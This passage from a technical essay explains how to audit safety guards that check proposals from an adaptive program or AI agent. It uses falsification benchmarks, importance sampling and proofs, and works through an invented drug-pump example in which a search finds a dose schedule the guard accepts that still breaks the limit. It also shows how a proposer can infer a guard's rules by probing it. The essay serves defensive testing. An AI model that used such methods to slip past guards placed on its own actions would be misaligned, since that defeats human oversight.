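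The way the interval is calculated probably explains this. In the 2021 paper, the confidence bounds come from the spread between repeated searches. If every search estimates the share as zero, there is no spread, and the interval shrinks to exactly zero even if all the searches made the same mistake. Pedrielli and colleagues replaced the bounds with a dash when this happened at 2,400 feet. The competition report prints zeros, and Khandait and colleagues state that they do not analyze the results in depth.

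Every search could also make the same mistake on the line of cars. The fixed format has 20 throttle values and 20 brake values, so the space has 40 dimensions. Cutting each dimension in half once would produce 2⁴⁰ boxes, about a trillion. Part-X runs at least 20 simulations each time it examines an undecided box, so 2,000 simulations allow at most 100 examinations. The F-16 test had only three dimensions, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave larger problems to later work.

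Part-X's result on CC4 is the more dangerous kind of error, because Part-X found no violation and nothing in its output would warn a tester. CC4 requires the gap between the last two cars to regularly stay at 8 or more for five seconds. CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight trials, and ATheNA and ConBO-LS in one each. In 2025, FReaK found violations in all ten. Part-X also found no violation of AFC33, a fuel-control requirement, and reported an upper bound of zero, while ForeSee and FlexiFal found violations in every trial.

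### Small regions can be easy to reach

The random results for AT52 and CCx show that their violating regions are not especially small. Part-X's ten successes alongside an upper bound of zero therefore don't show that it can find an almost vanishing region.

AT1, the car's speed limit, is a sounder example. Random search found no violation in 15,000 simulations, so by the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.02% of random inputs violate the limit. At that rate, 30 random inputs would include a violation less than 1% of the time. Part-X needed about 30 simulations on average to find one, and GLLMPro found one with its first simulation in every trial.

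Part-X could use the robustness score to guide its search, and GLLMPro could use knowledge about cars. The size of a violating region therefore indicates how often random proposals will enter it, but not how hard the region is for an optimizing proposer to find.

### Importance sampling

Sometimes a tester already knows how a violation can happen and wants to estimate how often it will happen in ordinary use. Random simulations may take too long to produce one. *Importance sampling* makes the violation common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for this.

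Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a sequence *x* in ordinary use, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. Each violation gets a weight of *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*) instead of 1. The estimated violation rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

For the pump, suppose again that one hour in 1,000 ends with three full doses, one in 1,000 begins with three, and the two are independent. The true rate is one violation per million resets. A tester runs 1,000 simulations in which each event has a probability of one half:

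- About 250 runs have both events, so they violate the limit.
- Each violation has a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.001 ÷ 0.5) = 0.000004.
- The estimate is 250 × 0.000004 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

With 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 5% of the answer. Ordinary random sampling would need more than 300 million runs to do as well.

The example works because the tester knows both probabilities and that the events are independent. If severe pain before a reset usually continues after it, the weights are wrong and the true rate could be hundreds of times higher, an error that more simulations would not reveal.

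The altered simulation also has to cover every way the violation can happen. Suppose there is a second route to an overdose, with a probability of one in 10,000 in ordinary use but only one in a million in the altered simulation. A tester who makes 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it and report only the first route's rate of one in a million, when the true rate is about 101 in a million. If the second route appears once, that run has a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, which is far too high.

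*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses adaptive stress testing to choose the altered distribution. A learning algorithm first finds likely failures. The simulation then draws some events from around the algorithm's choices and the rest from the ordinary distribution. Mixing the two prevents the weight at any single step from becoming too large.

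In the runway example, the exact failure probability is about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million samples, the method's estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. This estimate is imprecise, but ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure on average. Lipkis and Agogino warn that importance sampling can be unstable and describe a later method that avoids the problem.

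Even a perfect estimate applies only to ordinary use, not to a controller that is trying to cause a collision. When Lipkis and Agogino tested ACAS X for small drones with a learned policy controlling the simulated pilots, the policy produced a near collision 97% of the time.

### When only a proof will do

Estimates are enough when the proposer is stable and an occasional violation is tolerable. If the proposer can adapt or may be replaced, and a single violation would be unacceptable, the evidence has to cover every permitted sequence, which requires a proof or an exhaustive check.

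Checking every combination of state and input can take little computing time when the guard is small. Take the guard that lets an agent spend $100 a day, and suppose payments are in whole dollars. The stored total has 101 possible values and a payment can be from $1 to $100, so there are 10,100 combinations. A computer can quickly confirm that the guard never accepts a payment that takes the total above $100. The check covers any number of payments, because the guard's next decision depends only on the stored total and the next payment. Testing every sequence of payments would be impractical, since there are 10²⁰ ways to choose just ten payments.

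The computation needed rises quickly with the amount of data the guard has to store. If it keeps separate totals for ten recipients, there are about 10²⁰ possible combinations. If the limit applies to any 24-hour period and the guard stores the spending in each hour, there are more than 10²⁵ possible records.

Sometimes a proof can cover every possible record without listing them, however many there are. Suppose that before each payment, the guard adds up the payments from the last 24 hours and refuses the new one if it would take the total above $100. Each accepted payment then leaves the total within the limit, and between payments the total can only fall as time passes. The same kind of induction proves a backup switch safe. The proof assumes that no other payment can go through between the check and the transfer.

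Physical systems are much harder to verify because speed and position vary continuously. Lipkis and Agogino note that formal verification often requires strong assumptions about how a system behaves and is difficult for large, complex systems. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues point out that the problem is also undecidable in many practical cases, which means that no program can give a correct answer for every such system.

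Specialized tools can still handle some of them. *ARCH-COMP26 Nonlinear Dynamics* (Geretti, 2026) reports on six verification tools and seven benchmark problems. Bu, Kundu and colleagues (2026) cover four tools and eleven problems with simpler motion, in which each quantity changes at a constant rate until the system switches modes.

For a guard on a physical machine, it may be more realistic to prove or exhaustively check only the guard's own logic, such as its running totals and the order of its checks, and to test its assumptions about the machine by searching for failures. A search that finds nothing does not prove those assumptions, so the safety of the whole system still depends on them.

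## How to audit a guard layer, step by step

Corso and colleagues break the search for a failure into four steps: define a safety property, design a score, choose an algorithm, and run it until it finds a failure or has covered enough scenarios. An auditor of a guard also has to decide what the proposer can do, put the guard into the simulator, repair the gaps, search again, and check how well the search works.

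The drug pump can illustrate the whole procedure. This is still an invented example, and its numbers come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

### What the proposer controls and sees

Suppose one program controls two of the original pumps on the same line. It chooses the time and size of every dose, reads the clock, and learns whether each guard accepted the dose. It cannot change the guards' code, their logs or their clocks.

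Before searching, the auditor should write down what the generator can access, because this determines which results count. If a search defeats the guard by setting the clock forward, it has found a real danger, but the remedy is to remove the generator's access to the clock, since rewriting the dosing rules would not help.

It is safer to assume that the program has access to the guard's rules, because it could infer some of them from the guard's answers. For example, if the single-dose limit is a whole number of milliliters between 1 and 100, the program can find it in at most seven proposals by halving the range each time.

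### A specification the guard cannot influence

Someone who has not read the guard's rules should write the specification. For the pump, the specification is the pharmacists' limit of 30 mL in any 60 minutes. This leaves open whether a dose given at 10:00 still counts at 11:00. Here it does not, because a dose stops counting after exactly 60 minutes.

The score for a run is its robustness:

30 mL − the largest total from both pumps in any 60 minutes.

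Doses of 5 mL every 20 minutes score +15, and the burst of six full doses around 11:00 scores −30.

Suppose the auditor takes the hourly total from the guard's own log to save work. The burst then scores 0, because the guard's total reaches exactly 30 mL in each clock hour. The guard never lets that total go higher, so no sequence of doses could score below 0, and the search would never find the gap.

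Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of this mistake in an air traffic control simulator. One test checks the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack shape that a waiting aircraft flies over a fixed point, and allows an error of 6%. A planted fault cut the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% too narrow. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the same code at the same wrong speed. When Canedo took the expected value from published procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of 46 planted faults. These figures come from one author and one system, but in any system, no input can expose a fault that shifts both sides of a comparison equally.

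An independent specification can still be incomplete. In the same simulator, an aircraft once flew a correctly shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it should have been circling. A set of holding-pattern tests passed because they checked the order of the legs but not the aircraft's position.

The pump's specification may also have an omission, since 30 mL an hour adds up to 720 mL a day. One way to look for omissions is to show the pharmacists the most extreme runs that satisfy the specification and ask whether they would accept them.

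### The guard inside the simulator

The simulator should run the guard's actual code. A version rewritten from a description could easily implement "30 mL an hour" as a rolling total, and the search would then miss a gap that exists in the real guard. The guard's memory has to carry over from one dose to the next, and the simulation has to include the start of a new hour, midnight, restarts and daylight saving changes.

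A simulator that can save and restore its state also helps. Elimelech and colleagues describe planning methods from robotics that grow a tree of partial runs and check each branch as they extend it. For the pump, such a search could save the state at 10:59, after three full doses, and try many continuations without repeating the first hour.

Every simulator omits something, so it can produce false violations and miss real ones. The auditor can identify a false violation by replaying the doses on a real pump filled with water and weighing the output. Missed violations are harder to notice, so the search should also vary the simulator's assumptions.

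### From a safe schedule to an overdose

If the program can propose 0, 5 or 10 mL every minute for two hours, one pump has 3¹²⁰ possible schedules, or about 10⁵⁷. Nobody can try them all, but the score can guide a search. Suppose the search starts with 5 mL every 20 minutes from 10:00 to 11:40, makes one small change at a time, and keeps each one that lowers the score.

| Change | Largest total in any 60 minutes | Score |
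|---|---|---|
| None (starting schedule) | 15 mL | +15 |
| Raise the 10:40 dose to 10 mL | 20 mL | +10 |
| Raise the 11:00 dose to 10 mL | 25 mL | +5 |
| Raise the 10:20 dose to 10 mL | 30 mL | 0 |
| Move the 10:00 dose to 10:01 | 35 mL | −5 |

The last schedule breaks the pharmacists' limit, although the guard's totals for the two clock hours are only 25 and 20 mL. The guard accepted every dose with room to spare, so a log of its refusals would not show the problem.

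Raising the other three doses to 10 mL takes the score to −10, where the search gets stuck. For example, moving the 11:20 dose to any minute from 11:01 to 11:39 leaves the score unchanged. To reach −30, all six doses have to fall within the same 60 minutes, but the score does not improve as they start to move closer together.

The auditor can give the search a direction again by scoring the length of the dosing period instead. The patient now receives 60 mL over 99 minutes, from 10:01 to 11:40. The search makes progress whenever it shortens that period by moving the first dose later or the last dose earlier, and it can continue until it reaches the five-minute burst.

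Refusals can also make the score flat. If every proposed dose is 12 mL, the guard refuses them all, the patient receives nothing, and the score is +30. Changing the doses to 11 or 13 mL leaves the score at +30. Starting from a schedule that the guard accepts avoids this.

The search can also start close to the limit. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method for testing agents that play video games. The method looks for a successful run, backs up whenever it reaches a failure, and records the states from which one wrong move can make failure certain. It then goes back a few steps from each of these states and tries every combination of actions. An auditor could start the test just after the pump has given full doses at 10:57, 10:58 and 10:59, then try 0, 5 or 10 mL at each of the next three minutes. Of the 27 combinations, 26 break the limit.

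Random search is good enough for this gap, however. Suppose it places three full doses at random times in each of the two hours. The guard accepts all six. The schedule stays within the limit only if the first, second and third doses of the second hour each come at least as late in the hour as their counterparts in the first. Ignoring ties, this is true for 5 of the 20 equally likely orders, so 75% of these schedules break the limit, and the search usually finds one in one or two tries.

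The search also has to cover combinations of components, starting with both pumps running at once. Ten devices would make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Testing only the pairs could miss a failure like the one in ACAS X that needed three aircraft.

### Repair, proof and a second search

The repaired guard keeps one log for both pumps and refuses any dose that would take their combined total for the last 60 minutes above 30 mL. It checks and logs each dose in a single step, which prevents stale authorization.

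The proof of the new limit is short:

1. Take any 60-minute period that contains a dose, and call the time of its last dose *t*.
2. Every other dose in the period came less than 60 minutes before *t*, so the guard counted it when it checked the last dose.
3. The guard accepted the last dose, so the total was at most 30 mL.

This covers every sequence of proposals, but it assumes that the log is complete, that the clock measures elapsed time correctly, and that the patient receives each dose when the guard logs it. The second search should try to break these assumptions.

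Suppose the guard uses ordinary clock time. On the night the clocks go forward from 2:00 to 3:00, the program gives three full doses from 1:57 to 1:59. One minute later, the clock shows 3:00 and all three doses appear to be more than an hour old, so the guard accepts three more and the score is −30 again. A timer that counts elapsed minutes fixes this.

A kinked tube could produce the same score. If it holds back three full doses from 10:00 until 10:30, and three more arrive from 11:00, the patient receives 60 mL in about half an hour. The log correctly records when the pumps ran, so the guard needs a flow sensor.

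Repairs can also make a guard too strict. A simpler repair for one pump is to cut its clock-hour limit from 30 to 15 mL. Any 60-minute period touches at most two clock hours, so this also guarantees the pharmacists' limit. But if a patient needed 10 mL at 10:00 and again at 10:30, the guard would refuse the second dose even though the pharmacists' limit allows it. After each repair, the auditor should run ordinary schedules and count the refusals that the specification did not require.

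The rolling total does much better on this test because it blocks only doses that would exceed the limit. But if the second pump delivers saline, counting the saline would block safe doses of the drug.

### Planting faults to test the search

If the search finds nothing in the repaired guard, the guard may be safe or the search may be poor. *Mutation testing* helps tell these apart. Testers make many copies of a program, put one small fault in each, and count how many their tests catch.

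Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, propose a stricter way to count caught faults that suits guards. A test catches a fault only if the original program satisfies the requirement on that test and the faulty copy violates it. In their trials on an automatic transmission, several tests made a faulty copy behave differently without taking the engine or the car over its speed limit. Ordinary mutation testing would count those faults as caught, even though the requirement still held.

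An auditor could plant these faults in the repaired pump guard:

| Planted fault | Can it break the 30 mL limit? | What the search has to try |
|---|---|---|
| The log omits the second pump | Yes | Heavy dosing from both pumps |
| The log forgets doses after 59 minutes | Yes | A dose in the last minute before an earlier one stops counting |
| A restart empties the log | Yes | Full doses before and after a restart |
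| The limit is 34 mL instead of 30 | Yes | Doses that are not multiples of 5 mL |
| The guard refuses a total of exactly 30 mL | No | – |
| The single-dose limit is 100 mL instead of 10 | No | – |

Only the four dangerous faults should count towards the result, so a search that catches three of them scores 75%. If it misses the 34 mL limit, its choice of doses may be the reason. If every dose is a multiple of 5 mL, the total goes straight from 30 to 35 mL, and the faulty guard behaves exactly like the correct one.

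The fault in the single-dose limit is harmless only under this specification. The guard still limits the patient to a rolling total of 30 mL in any 60 minutes, but it would allow all 30 mL in one dose. If the 10 mL rule exists for a medical reason, the pharmacists left a requirement out of the specification.

Small coding mistakes are easier to plant than design errors, and a search may be good at finding one kind but not the other. The original clock-hour guard therefore also belongs in the set.

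### What planted faults have revealed

Mutation testing has exposed weak tests in industry. In *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026) tried it on three control models from DUCO, a company that makes ventilation systems. DUCO's existing tests caught 250 of 459 planted faults.

The tests for one model covered every decision and condition but still missed 16 of 89 faults. Another model had 21 tests. The best one caught 130 of 324 faults, and the other 20 added only three. Running that comparison took 3.6 hours.

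Some of the 209 missed faults were harmless, so the raw count understates how good the tests were. For example, changing element-by-element multiplication to matrix multiplication makes no difference when the multiplier is a single number. Kavak and colleagues had to identify most such cases by hand.

A single search run may give a misleading result. In *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023), only 10–15% of repeated experiments with a small set of tests caught every planted fault. An auditor should repeat the search with different random seeds and report all the results, including the worst.

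Another approach is to generate whole systems for the search to attack. The tool FalBenchGen generated five systems that were added to the ARCH-COMP competition in 2025. Each is a neural network trained on an artificial data set for one requirement. In 2026, the tools that tried the third system succeeded in between one and ten of their ten trials, so it separates good searches from poor ones.

The second system is less useful, because no tool found a violation of its requirement in either year. Khandait and colleagues say the networks were trained on runs that satisfy a given formula, which does not guarantee that a violation exists, so the tools may all have missed one or there may be none to find. Each fault planted in a guard should come with at least one run that triggers it, so that if a tool finds nothing, it has clearly missed the fault.

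### Comparing searches fairly

The auditor should give random search the same budget as the guided methods. When a guard's code runs in a millisecond, time or money measures that budget more fairly than the number of simulations. gpt-oss-20b needed 4.4 seconds for each attempt on the transmission, and in that time random search could test the pump's guard 4,400 times.

An audit also benefits from methods that fail for different reasons, including at least one that ignores the score, which could be random sampling or a language model that reads the guard's rules and the specification. The shape of the inputs can matter as much as the algorithm. Bursts are a good first choice for the pump because short pulses quickly violate many of the standard requirements for physical systems.

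For every method, the auditor should record which rules and branches the runs reached. If no run restarted the pump, the search provides no evidence about restarts, even if it tried millions of schedules.

In AI safety and security research, attackers who adapt to a defense have repeatedly broken defenses that had passed fixed tests. Planted faults and old counterexamples also become a fixed test once the programmers have seen them, so each new version of the guard needs a fresh search that adapts to its outputs.

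### What the report should disclose

ARCH-COMP requires enough detail for someone else to repeat each result. According to Khandait and colleagues, participants submit the model and requirement, the starting conditions, the complete input, and whether they expect that input to cause a violation. They also give the robustness value if they have one. An audit of a guard should include the same details for each counterexample, along with:

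- what the proposer could control and see
- the specification, who wrote it, and whether they had read the guard's rules
- the versions of the guard and the simulator, and the known differences between the simulator and the real system
- every search method the auditor tried, including those that found nothing, with its budget and the result of random search at equal cost
- the rules and branches that no run reached
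- the planted faults that the search caught and missed, and the reasons for calling any of them harmless
- the repairs, the results of the second search, and how often the repaired guard refused ordinary proposals that the specification allowed
- the assumptions behind any proof or estimated violation rate.

Publishing a counterexample can help an attacker, because one list of doses would work on every pump with the same software. The auditor should first send the exact sequence to the manufacturer and an independent checker.

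Hospitals still need a warning while they wait for the repair. The public report could state that the pump can deliver twice the permitted volume and recommend a temporary limit of 15 mL per clock hour, or 7.5 mL per pump when two share a line. These limits would block some useful doses, but they would guarantee that the volume delivered stays within the pharmacists' limit without new software.

Once hospitals have installed the repair, the auditor should publish the full attack sequence so that makers of other pumps can test for the same gap. Keeping it secret for longer would achieve little, because the attack is easy to work out from the two rules.
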